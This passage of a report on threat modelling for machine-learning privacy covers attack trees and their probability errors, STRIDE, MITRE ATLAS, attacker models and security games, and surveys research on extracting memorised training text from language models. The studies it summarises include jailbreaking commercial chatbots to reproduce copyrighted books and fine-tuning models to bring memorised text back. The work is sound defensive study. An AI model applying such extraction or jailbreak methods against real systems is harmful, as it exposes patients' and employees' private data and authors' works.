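An error of four percentage points is minor when the inputs are guesses, but it grows with the number of routes that share the step. Suppose people at ten clinics each try route A, and their chances of knowing the opening and sending enough queries are independent. The formula gives a 77 per cent chance that at least one of them gets the record. The correct answer is just under 30 per cent, because all ten fail if the model has not memorised the record.

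Redrawing the tree also solves the problem here. Analysts can place memorisation above the two routes that need it:

- Obtain the named patient's record (OR)
  - Recover it from the model (AND)
    - The model has memorised the record: 0.3
    - Get access to what it memorised (OR)
      - Know how the record begins and send enough queries: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
      - Obtain the fine-tuned weights: 0.4
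  - Steal the stored patient notes: 0.01

This tree has the same three routes, but each leaf now occurs only once, and the ordinary formula gives 0.21.

Mauw and Oostdijk identified the condition that decides whether such rearrangements are harmless. The AND rule must distribute over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition in school algebra. Cost passes this test, because adding x to the smaller of y and z gives the same result as adding x to both and then taking the smaller:

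x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

The formula for at least one route does not pass. If x is the probability of memorisation and y and z are the probabilities of the other steps, the two arrangements give:

Memorisation drawn once: x(y + z − yz) = xy + xz − xyz

Memorisation drawn twice: xy + xz − x²yz

The last terms differ unless one of the probabilities is zero or x is one. The second arrangement has x² because it multiplies by the chance of memorisation twice when both routes work, although the model memorises the record only once.

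Analysts cannot always redraw a tree so that every leaf occurs once. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues instead convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each leaf comes up at most once on any path. Engineers have long used such diagrams to calculate the probability that a machine fails. The diagram for the hospital needs five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no | Chance of success from here |
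|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the model memorised the record? (0.3) | Go to 2 | Go to 5 | 0.21 |
| 2. Can the attacker obtain the weights? (0.4) | Success | Go to 3 | 0.67 |
| 3. Does the attacker know how the record begins? (0.5) | Go to 4 | Go to 5 | 0.46 |
| 4. Can the attacker send enough queries? (0.9) | Success | Go to 5 | 0.90 |
| 5. Can the attacker steal the stored notes? (0.01) | Success | Failure | 0.01 |

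Analysts fill in the last column from the bottom up, and the top entry is the result for the whole tree. At question 4, for example, the attacker succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and, if that fails, still has a 0.01 chance of stealing the notes, so the total probability is 0.901.

The method can be slow for large trees. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that even finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches share steps, so probably no method is fast for every tree. The diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of leaves, but they are usually compact in practice. A tree with five or even fifty leaves shouldn't take long to analyse.

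### When a shared step makes an attack look too expensive

The cost rules can also err in a more dangerous direction. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an abstract example with three steps that cost 3, 2 and 4. In hospital terms, an attacker might need both the first part of a record and the model's weights. They can buy the first part from a clerk for 3, or get it with a stolen administrator password that costs 2. They can get the weights with the same password, or by bribing an engineer for 4.

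Working up the tree gives a cost of min(3, 2) + min(2, 4) = 4. But the attacker needs to buy the password only once, so the attack actually costs 2.

Under Mauw and Oostdijk's definitions, 4 is the right answer. They allow a step to occur more than once in a route and count it each time, whereas Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues count each step once. Each way of counting suits some steps. A guard may want a new bribe for every visit, but a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it. Memorisation is like the password, since every later attack can use the result of the same training run.

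Skill is safer to score because an attack requires only as much skill as its hardest step, so counting that step twice doesn't change the score.

### Why attacks on models often share causes

All the routes through a model depend on what one training run left in its weights. A clinic that sends queries, a thief who copies the file and a researcher who tests for membership are all looking for traces of the same record. If the model has memorised that record, all three are likely to do better. In an office burglary, by contrast, whether a window is unlocked has little bearing on whether the alarm works.

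Knowing the opening of the record may be another step that both routes share. Route B assumes that the weights are enough, but someone who has them must still give the model some text to continue. They can try many more openings than a clinic could, so the weights may be enough. If they are not, both routes need the known opening, and the correct probability falls from 0.21 to 0.15. This is a bigger change than correcting the independence error, and applying a formula would not have revealed it.

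Some shared causes do not appear in the tree. The hospital may keep its model weights and patient notes in the same cloud account, so that one break-in exposes both, but the tree shows the two thefts as separate, unconnected leaves. A decision diagram would not help, because it removes only repeated leaves, and these two are different. The analysts have to notice the connection and draw the break-in as its own step.

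This limits how far people can reuse attack trees, which Schneier claimed as one of their advantages. An analyst who includes PGP in a larger system needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree, and can leave its details to a specialist. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also calculate parts of a tree separately, but only where a part connects to the rest through its root alone. A hospital could safely reuse a tree of ways to break into its building if nothing else in the analysis depended on the same steps. If one team scored extraction and another scored the theft of weights, and each passed on a single number, anyone combining the numbers would not see that both attacks share the memorisation step, and would repeat the independence error.

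### Trying out defences

Schneier also used trees to compare countermeasures. In the safe example, the cheapest attack that needed no special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to the person who knew the combination. If a pay rise made that person demand $80,000, the burglar would switch to threats, and the cost of opening the safe would increase only to $60,000.

The hospital's analysts can do the same with probabilities. The table shows the effect of making one leaf ten times less likely and leaving the others unchanged.

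| Leaf made ten times less likely | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Stealing the stored notes | 0.20 |
| Obtaining the weights | 0.15 |
| Sending enough queries | 0.14 |
| Memorisation | 0.03 |

Reducing memorisation weakens both route A and route B, whereas restricting queries leaves route B open and guarding the weights leaves route A open. After memorisation is reduced, ordinary theft of the notes accounts for about a third of the remaining risk, up from a very small share. These results depend on the invented inputs, especially the 0.3 for memorisation, which researchers can partly replace with measurements.

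*ML Lifecycle*, a set of teaching slides on STRIDE-AI, describes adding a security control as pruning the tree. Their example is a tree for tampering with training data, in which an attacker can inject new items or modify existing ones. Pruning fits defences that remove a step completely. If the hospital leaves this patient's notes out of the training data, for example, routes A and B disappear. Most defences only make a step harder or less likely, so the branch should stay in the tree with a new value.

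Mauw and Oostdijk use the total cost of the defences as their example of a quantity that analysts cannot calculate from the leaves upwards. The hospital can block a route by blocking any one of its steps, so the AND rule takes the cheapest defence. It must block every route, so the OR rule adds the costs of blocking each one. Suppose that preventing memorisation costs 10, protecting the stored notes costs 5 and every other defence costs at least 15. The first version of the hospital's tree gives 10 + 10 + 5 = 25, because preventing memorisation is counted on both route A and route B. The redrawn version gives 10 + 5 = 15, which is what the hospital would pay.

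### Trees for confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy

The hospital's tree covers one goal, but an attacker can have many goals against a machine-learning system. *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) organises them by the property an attack would violate: confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy. Analysts first describe the system's architecture and identify its assets under various operating scenarios. They then use attack trees to model possible attacks and evaluate the risk at each node, which Hoseini and colleagues consider one of the most important steps in determining the overall risk. Hoseini and colleagues drew the threats and their root causes from a review of academic papers.

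Organising trees by property gives the analysts four fixed starting points, so they are less likely to stop after the attacks they already had in mind. It also separates some attacks that have a lot in common. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), which uses the same four properties, describes confidentiality and privacy attacks as closely related in goal and method. At the hospital, stealing the weights violates the model's confidentiality, but it is also a step towards the patient's record and therefore part of a privacy violation.

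Schneier noted that trees for different goals might share nodes or whole branches. This overlap causes no problem when analysts use the trees to find attacks, but if they add up the risk scores at the roots, they count the theft of the weights twice, under both confidentiality and privacy. Scoring individual nodes within a single tree needs similar care, as the memorisation leaf shows.

The root also limits what analysts will look for. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) applies the method to evasion, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. An attacker can do this without recovering any training data, so a team that borrowed a tree for evasion would still need another one for extraction and inversion.

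### Combining attack trees with STRIDE

An attack tree is not based on a diagram of the system, so nothing prompts analysts to check a particular data flow. Several studies therefore combine attack trees with STRIDE.

Alatwi and Morisset (2022), in *Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied software that uses machine learning to spot suspicious network traffic. They drew an attack tree for threats that exploit weaknesses in the learning algorithms, and applied STRIDE to the system's data flows to find further technical threats. The two methods produced 46 possible threats. Jaal and Bahsi object that this splits the analysis into two frameworks, one for attacks on the model and one for conventional attacks. This matters for training data because a single route can include both kinds of attack. In the hospital's tree, route B begins with a conventional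 attack, the theft of a file, and ends with the recovery of a memorised record.

Jaal's master's thesis, *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (2024), combines the methods more closely. It first applies STRIDE to each part of a healthcare system's diagram, then works through STRIDE's own attack trees for selected parts, partly to test whether the trees suit machine learning. Michael Howard and others wrote these trees for each pairing of a STRIDE category with a type of diagram element.

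The main branches of the tree for information disclosure from a data flow cover someone who observes the messages or the channel, either because protection is weak or missing or because the attacker has got between the two ends. Jaal applied this tree to the flow of training data and judged that it covered the relevant threats well. The corresponding tree for data stores fitted the model registry less well. Some branches seemed irrelevant, including side channels (leaks through physical signs such as timing) and failures to put data into a standard form, but the rest could still describe the theft of a model. These trees would therefore help the hospital's analysts with routes B and C.

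They would help less with route A. Jaal lists the reconstruction of training data as a threat to the flow of predictions, and suggests that an attacker might intercept the queries and answers. But a clinic, like an employee using the personnel chatbot, receives the answers without intercepting anything. The data-flow tree needs another branch for an authorised recipient who learns more from the answers than the hospital intended, with the three steps of route A below it.

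Jaal also states that attacks specific to machine learning require some form of conventional attack first. In a later paper, Jaal and Bahsi say only that this is so in various situations. The later claim is better, because an outsider would need to steal a clinic's login before trying route A, but someone who works at the clinic already has one. If the analysts added login theft to route A for everyone, with a probability of 0.1, the route's probability would fall from 0.135 to 0.0135, and they would underestimate the risk from the clinics' own staff by a factor of ten.

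## What does an analysis that starts from the attacker add?

Route A in the hospital's attack tree was much harder for an outsider than for someone who works at a clinic. An attacker-centred analysis accounts for such differences from the start, because analysts decide who the attacker is and what that person wants, knows and can access before working out which attacks are possible.

Suppose a receptionist at one of the clinics wants to see a neighbour's patient record. The receptionist knows the neighbour's name and date of birth, and can send the model questions and read its answers. That is enough to try extraction, but not gradient inversion, because the receptionist never sees the gradients. If a cloud firm runs part of the training, its engineers see the gradients but may have no way to query the finished model. The analyst therefore needs a separate list of attacks for each attacker,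 even though the system is the same.

### Methods and records

PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) is a well-known method that builds the attacker's view into a longer process. It has seven stages:

1. Set the organisation's objectives, such as keeping patient notes confidential.
2. Define the technical scope.
3. Break the system down, usually with data flow diagrams.
4. Analyse threats, using evidence about real attackers.
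5. Look for weaknesses that those attackers could use.
6. Model the attacks, often with attack trees, and test whether they would work.
7. Assess the remaining risk and choose countermeasures.

PASTA therefore still needs a diagram. It is also a general method with no list of attacks on models, so the hospital would need another source for the fourth stage.

*ATLAS*, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques by the attacker's aims, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration (getting data out). It is unrelated to the chip-security method of the same name. The 2026 version includes a group of entries for attackers who query a model, each with a maturity rating. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown that the technique works, and "Realized" means that someone has used it in a real incident.

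| Entry | What the attacker does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | Obtains private information by querying the model | Realized |
| Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Works out whether a record was in the training set | Feasible |
| Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) | Reconstructs training data from confidence scores | Feasible |
| Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Trains a copy of the model on its answers | Realized |

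The first entry covers the other three, and its high rating may come from model copying. An analyst who read only that entry could wrongly conclude that criminals had already used membership inference or inversion.

None of the four describes a language model that repeats its training text. The closest match is LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057), which MITRE added in 2023 for prompts that make a language model reveal sensitive information, including from its training data. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) nevertheless list leakage through memorisation among the threats missing from *ATLAS* in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. That claim may be fair for the 26 real-world *ATLAS* incidents they drew on, but it is too strong for the *ATLAS* techniques.

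A catalogue entry also leaves much of the work to the analyst. MITRE's separate catalogue of defences has a page called *Invert AI Model*, which repeats the definition of inversion but does not link it to any part of a system that defenders could protect. The entries do not set out exactly what an attacker needs, and an analyst must know this to decide whether the receptionist could carry out an attack.

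### Deriving attacks from capabilities

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) defines eleven kinds of access and eight kinds of knowledge, and states which of them each of 21 attack techniques requires. An attacker may have one without the other. For example, they may know which public model a company started from without having the company's fine-tuned weights.

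Their simplest entry for reconstructing training data is a black-box attack. The attacker needs two things:

- **Access:** the ability to query the model and receive either confidence scores or only the chosen label.
- **Knowledge:** a general idea of the model's task.

Suppose that the hospital has a model f that sorts medical scans by condition. The attacker trains a second network, the decoder D, to turn the model's scores back into scans. Training adjusts D to make this error as small as possible on average:

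error = ‖D(f(x)) − x‖²

Here x is a scan, f(x) is the list of scores that the hospital's model returns for it, and the double bars measure the difference between two images. The attacker never changes f. Once D works well, the attacker gives it the scores for a patient's scan and receives an approximation of that scan.

Working through the entry shows that it omits two requirements, although Bitton and colleagues have categories for both. The attacker needs a collection of scans resembling the hospital's to train the decoder ("surrogate data access"). To reconstruct a particular patient's scan, the attacker also needs the scores that the model gave that scan ("prediction access").

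If the model returns only a label, D receives the same input for every scan with that label, so it can return only one image for all of them, at best a typical scan for the condition. Withholding the scores would therefore stop this attack from reconstructing an individual patient's scan, although the entry lists label-only access as sufficient too.

Bitton and colleagues turn such requirements into rules for MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs. An attack graph is like an attack tree, except that several routes can pass through the same node. Their published examples cover other attacks, but rules for the scan model could follow the same pattern:

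- An attacker can reconstruct a scan IF they can query the model AND know its task AND have similar scans AND have the target's scores.
- An attacker can query the model IF the prediction service accepts queries AND they can reach it over the network.

The program starts with facts about the system, such as which machines can communicate, and applies the rules until they produce no new facts. Analysts don't have to think of each route, but they have to write a rule for every kind of attack. If they copied the entry above without adding the two requirements it lacks, the program would report routes for attackers who could not complete them.

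In their demonstration, Bitton and colleagues modelled a company with a public website, a prediction service and an internal store of training data. They looked for ways an attacker could make the model give wrong answers. One route used only queries. The other began with a break-in at the web server (probability 0.71), continued through a flaw in the data store (0.61) and ended with the attacker corrupting the training data (0.35). After weighting by impact, they scored the routes at 0.2 and 0.1.

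The second route matters for privacy too. If the flaw also let the intruder read the data store, the first two steps would expose the training data with a probability of 0.71 × 0.61 ≈ 0.43, without any attack on the model. A graph that combines ordinary break-ins with attacks on models can show this risk.

However, attack graphs, like attack trees, can overstate the risk when routes share a step. Bitton and colleagues' formula for alternative routes assumes that they are independent, even when both pass through the same memorisation node.

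### Six common attackers

Analysts also need to decide which attackers to consider. They can start with the six common attacker models that Liao and colleagues drew from their survey of generative AI research.

| Attacker model | Actor | Access | Data at risk | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-to-system | The AI system or its operator | What users type or upload | Users' inputs, and traits inferred from them | 13% |
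| System-to-user | A user | The system's outputs | Pre-training data, fine-tuning data, hidden instructions | 45% |
| Pre-training to fine-tuning | The party that fine-tunes the model | The system's outputs | Pre-training data | 13% |
| System-to-agent | A compromised model inside an application | Permissions given to the agent | Fine-tuning data, data from connected applications | 4% |
| Agent-to-system | An AI agent | Permissions on the user's system | Users' files and logs, data from connected tools | 13% |
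| Residual leakage | A participant in shared training or computing | Gradients, activations and other intermediate values | Pre-training data, fine-tuning data, users' inputs | 24% |

The largest group, 45 per cent of the papers, concerns a user who reads the system's outputs. The shares reflect researchers' attention, and perhaps how easy it is to experiment with a chatbot, rather than how often each attack happens. A company that treated them as likelihoods would probably underestimate the attackers that few people have studied.

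The shares add up to 112 per cent. Some papers may belong to more than one group, but the figure for the party that fine-tunes the model looks wrong. Liao and colleagues cite only two papers for that attacker, which would be about 3 per cent of the survey, so there is less evidence on it than the table indicates.

The access column is also too brief for that attacker. According to the fuller description, the party both reads outputs and designs the fine-tuning to bring back training data the model had partly forgotten. An analyst who relied on the table alone might filter outputs to stop this attack and leave the fine-tuning service unguarded.

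### Writing the attacker as a game

The most exact way to describe an attacker is a security game, an idea from cryptography. A challenger sets up the system and hides a secret. The attacker receives certain information, makes a guess and wins if the guess is right. In *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023) collected the games that researchers had written for machine learning and proved how they relate to one another.

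The reconstruction game begins with a training algorithm T, a training set S with one record missing, and a range of plausible values for that record.

1. The challenger draws a secret record z from the plausible values.
2. The challenger trains the model on S and z together: θ ← T(S ∪ {z}).
3. The attacker receives T, S and the trained model θ, and returns a guess z̃.

The attacker wins if the difference between z and z̃ is no more than a chosen limit. This attacker is deliberately made very strong: it has white-box access and knows every training record except one.

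Changing the first line turns the game into membership inference:

1. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose z from two known records, z₀ and z₁.

The attacker now only has to tell whether z₀ or z₁ was in the training set. If a reconstruction differs from the true record by less than half the difference between z₀ and z₁, it must be closer to the true record than to the other, so the attacker can name the closer one. An attacker whose reconstructions are that accurate 90 per cent of the time will therefore win the membership game at least 90 per cent of the time.

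Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, use a similar game in which the attacker can only query the model. The list of possible secrets determines the type of attack:

| Possible secrets | Attack |
|---|---|
| A given record, or no record | Membership inference |
| A record with each possible value of one unknown field | Attribute inference |
| Every value that a secret could take, such as all credit card numbers | Extraction of that secret |

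A game also forces researchers to say what counts as success. If 80 per cent of the hospital's patients don't smoke, someone who has never seen the model can guess "non-smoker" and be right 80 per cent of the time. Salem and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's advantage over such a baseline:

advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An attack that is right 85 per cent of the time has an advantage of (0.85 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.25. Its success rate alone would make it look much more powerful.

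Small differences between games can change the conclusion. Salem and colleagues prove that, under the standard versions of the membership inference and reconstruction games, a model that resists membership inference does not necessarily resist reconstruction, even though reconstruction might seem harder. This is because the two games give the attacker different knowledge. In the standard membership game, the attacker knows only the general distribution of the data.

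For example, suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 10,000 employees. Someone who knows 9,999 of the salaries can multiply the average by 10,000 and subtract the salaries they know to get the last one exactly. But someone who knows only the general distribution of salaries learns almost nothing about whether a particular salary went into the average, because one salary barely changes it. So the hospital should not treat a reassuring result from a standard membership test as proof that nobody can reconstruct a record.

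The result also depends on who picks the target. If the challenger picks at random, the game measures the average patient's risk, whereas an attacker's pick makes it measure the worst case, which may be a patient with a very rare disease. Analysts can also write a product decision into the game, for instance by allowing 1,000 queries and returning only labels, so that they examine a service as it really works, between the extremes of black-box and white-box access.

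Games are less suitable for analysing attackers who take part in training. They run as a sequence of steps, whereas federated learning has many participants who act at the same time. Salem and colleagues consider games a poor direct fit for federated learning and leave open whether other formal methods would work better. This poor fit rules out games for part of the residual-leakage group, the second largest in the survey by Liao and colleagues.

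### Attackers that a diagram can hide

An attacker-centred analysis treats the hospital's clinics as possible attackers, although the diagram shows them only as authorised recipients of predictions. *ATLAS* has an entry for this kind of access (AML.T0040), in which the attacker uses the model's query interface legitimately. The hospital then has to consider what a paying customer could learn from thousands of permitted queries, which stronger passwords would not limit.

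A client that fine-tunes a model is even easier to overlook. In the personnel chatbot's diagram, the company is the defender and the supplier is an outside party that might have planted a backdoor. To the supplier, the company is a potential attacker, because it can choose fine-tuning data that makes the supplier's training records extractable again. The company's engineers have little reason to list this threat, as the records at risk belong to someone else, so the supplier needs its own analysis.

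People who contribute training data can be attackers too. On a diagram, their data flows inwards, so analysts would naturally check it for tampering that makes the model less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues show that tampering can also expose other people's data. Their game has an added step in which the attacker contributes some training data before the challenger trains the model.

The attacker has to add records that make the model's output depend on whether the original target record is in the training data. Adding many copies of the target would not work, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the original was there. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels an image by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours in the training data. With five neighbours, the attacker adds four copies of the target, two with the right label and two with the wrong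 one, and a slightly different image with the wrong label. If the original is in the training set, it votes with the four copies and the right label wins by three votes to two. If it is not, the slightly different image takes its place and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore learn from one query whether the original was there.

The results are less clear-cut for neural networks, but the attack still works. In a test on a standard image collection, adding eight images, about 0.02 per cent of the training set, raised the rate at which the attacker recognised that a targeted image was in the training set from 7 to 59 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Adding 64 sentences to a language model's training data cut the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit secret from 9,018 to 230. If employees can edit some of the text in the personnel records, the company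 should count them as contributors to the training data as well as users.

### Leaks without an attacker

Some leaks happen without an attacker. An employee might ask the personnel chatbot to draft a routine letter and receive a colleague's salary in the reply, without seeking confidential information or using special knowledge. Liao and colleagues warn that a generative system may misread a request and its context, and share one person's data with another. They also put "malicious" in brackets when they describe the user who reads a system's outputs, so their description can include users who receive private data by accident.

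The other methods leave less room for an employee who means no harm. A security game measures how often an attacker guesses a secret, and this employee never makes a guess. Bitton and colleagues' example rules require the person to be malicious, so a graph built on the same pattern would contain no route for this employee. A company that trusts its staff might conclude from such an analysis that it doesn't need to check the chatbot's answers.

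LINDDUN handles this case better, because analysts can record that the chat service may disclose a salary without deciding why anyone asked. An attacker-centred team can partly address this weakness by adding to its list an ordinary user who only wants help with everyday work. The team would then test the chatbot with typical requests and count how often the answers contain personal data. The result could differ greatly from a skilled attacker's success rate, and the company needs both, since many more people will use the chatbot than attack it.

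## How much training data have researchers extracted from language models?

Researchers who tried to extract ordinary training passages from two large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded between 0.6 and 2.6 per cent of the time. Researchers have also recovered almost the entire text of a handful of famous books. To use either result in a threat model, an analyst needs to know what the researchers counted as an extraction and how they chose the text.

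### Counting an extraction

The standard test is discoverable extraction. Researchers take 100 tokens from a document they know was in the training data, give the model the first 50 and let it write another 50. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt produces the same continuation. The extraction succeeds if the model's 50 tokens, about 37 words, exactly match the next 50 in the document. The test suits base models, which continue a text, better than chatbots, which tend to reply to it.

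Greedy decoding can miss text that the model often produces. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1. The greedy continuation ends with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so the test fails. But chatbots typically sample, picking each token at random according to its probability. When this model samples, it writes the exact text about 14 per cent of the time.

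Probabilistic extraction, which Hayes and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, measures that chance directly. If p is the probability that a single sample gives the exact continuation, the probability of at least one success in n samples is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and 300 samples, 0.99^300 is about 0.05, so the attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The formula is correct here because the weights are fixed and each sample is drawn independently. It overstated the risk in the hospital's attack tree, where two routes depended on the same uncertain step.

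| Chance per sample | Average samples per success | Samples for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 14.3% (the *Gatsby* quotation) | 7 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

Researchers with the weights can run the whole 100-token passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities it gives to the last 50 tokens, instead of drawing these samples. An outsider who sees only text has to sample and then recognise the right continuation among the wrong ones. In their study of memorised books, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 per cent, but point out that an attacker would have no way to tell which of a thousand answers was the real text.

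Near-verbatim extraction also accepts small differences, typically up to five edits in 50 tokens, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The probability of extraction is then the total probability of all continuations that are close enough to the original. There are too many to add up one by one, because a model with 32,000 possible tokens has more than a trillion continuations within two replacements of the original. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore search only the most likely ones. Their method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. It may miss some, so the total is a lower bound. Counting near-verbatim continuations raises the probability of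 extracting the *Gatsby* quotation from 14 per cent to at least 72 per cent.

Researchers compared the methods on a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers have published that data.

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is four times the lowest for the same model and passages. Rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so lucky guesses alone don't explain the higher rates from the looser methods. The appropriate tolerance depends on what the attacker wants. For example, a patient's diagnosis is still exposed if a comma is misplaced, but a phone number is useless with one wrong digit.

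### From GPT-2 to whole books

In a 2021 paper, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker without access to the model's weights could extract hundreds of exact training sequences from GPT-2. Later work found that extraction increases with model size and with how often a passage is repeated in the training data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce training text despite its safeguards. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a substitute collection of likely training data. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

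Most of this research reported average rates over many short passages. Cooper and colleagues instead measured how much of each book a model had memorised. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They picked 100 at random. The other 100 included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

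For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated the extraction probability at every position. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable 50-token continuation. The table gives the coverage of two novels at three minimum extraction probabilities.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
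|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

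Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Models of similar size also differed greatly on the same book. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B. An analyst therefore can't use a model's size alone to predict how much it has memorised.

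High coverage does not by itself mean that someone could extract the book, because each test starts with 50 tokens of the real text. An attacker who worked this way would already need much of the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested *Harry Potter* again, giving Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and having it continue from its own output. It generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case. The result also depended on searching for the most likely text, which many commercial services don't let their customers do.

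To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same measurements on four books from 2025, which the Llama models could not have seen. In one, a novel with about 62,000 test passages, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

### Books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open-weight base models lack, including training to refuse certain requests and filters on their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They used thirteen books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and a control book published after the models were trained. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue and, if that worked, kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages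 of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book.

The table shows one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
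| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the requests without a jailbreak. However, Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some early attempts, and Ahmed and colleagues changed their settings and requests before the runs they report, so an ordinary user might not have got the same result at the first attempt.

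The table can't be used to rank the models either, because the researchers ran each one with different settings, chosen to extract as much as possible. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score is little evidence of how much of the book its weights contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94 per cent of four books, two of them still in copyright, but most experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less.

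All four models failed at the first step on the control book, as expected. They also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that a book was absent from a model's training data.

These systems also change quickly. By the time Ahmed and colleagues published their findings, after a 90-day disclosure period, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, though the method still worked on some of the systems.

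### Fine-tuning on one author to recover others

Only a few papers in the survey by Liao and colleagues covered an attacker who fine-tunes a supplier's model. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, studied this attacker using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and 81 copyrighted books. They fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into the full text of an author's books. They then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning, so any long passage the models reproduced had to come from their original training.

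In one set of tests, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. The models reproduced long passages from many of these books, and the longest passage in the whole study exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well on the one book they tried, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered far less. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real literary text lets a model recall what it memorised during its original training.

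They measured the overall effect with their own version of coverage, the share of a book's words that lie in any match of at least five consecutive words. They generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and pooled the matches. Average coverage was 35 per cent when the fine-tuning and test books had the same author and 49 per cent in the Murakami tests. GPT-4o averaged 7 per cent before fine-tuning.

The researchers ran a further check on Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from both before and after its chatbot training. Coverage reached 92 per cent in the base model, fell to between 10 and 25 per cent in the chatbot, and rose to between 50 and 80 per cent after fine-tuning. This suggests that chatbot training suppressed the memorised text without removing it.

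Coverage of individual books was also closely correlated across GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, at 0.90 or more for every pair. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the three developers trained on much of the same material.

### Objections to the fine-tuning results

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that these coverage figures are invalid. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and mainly disputes the short matches. Cooper co-wrote the 200-book, commercial-model and near-verbatim studies, and so has a stake in how the field measures extraction.

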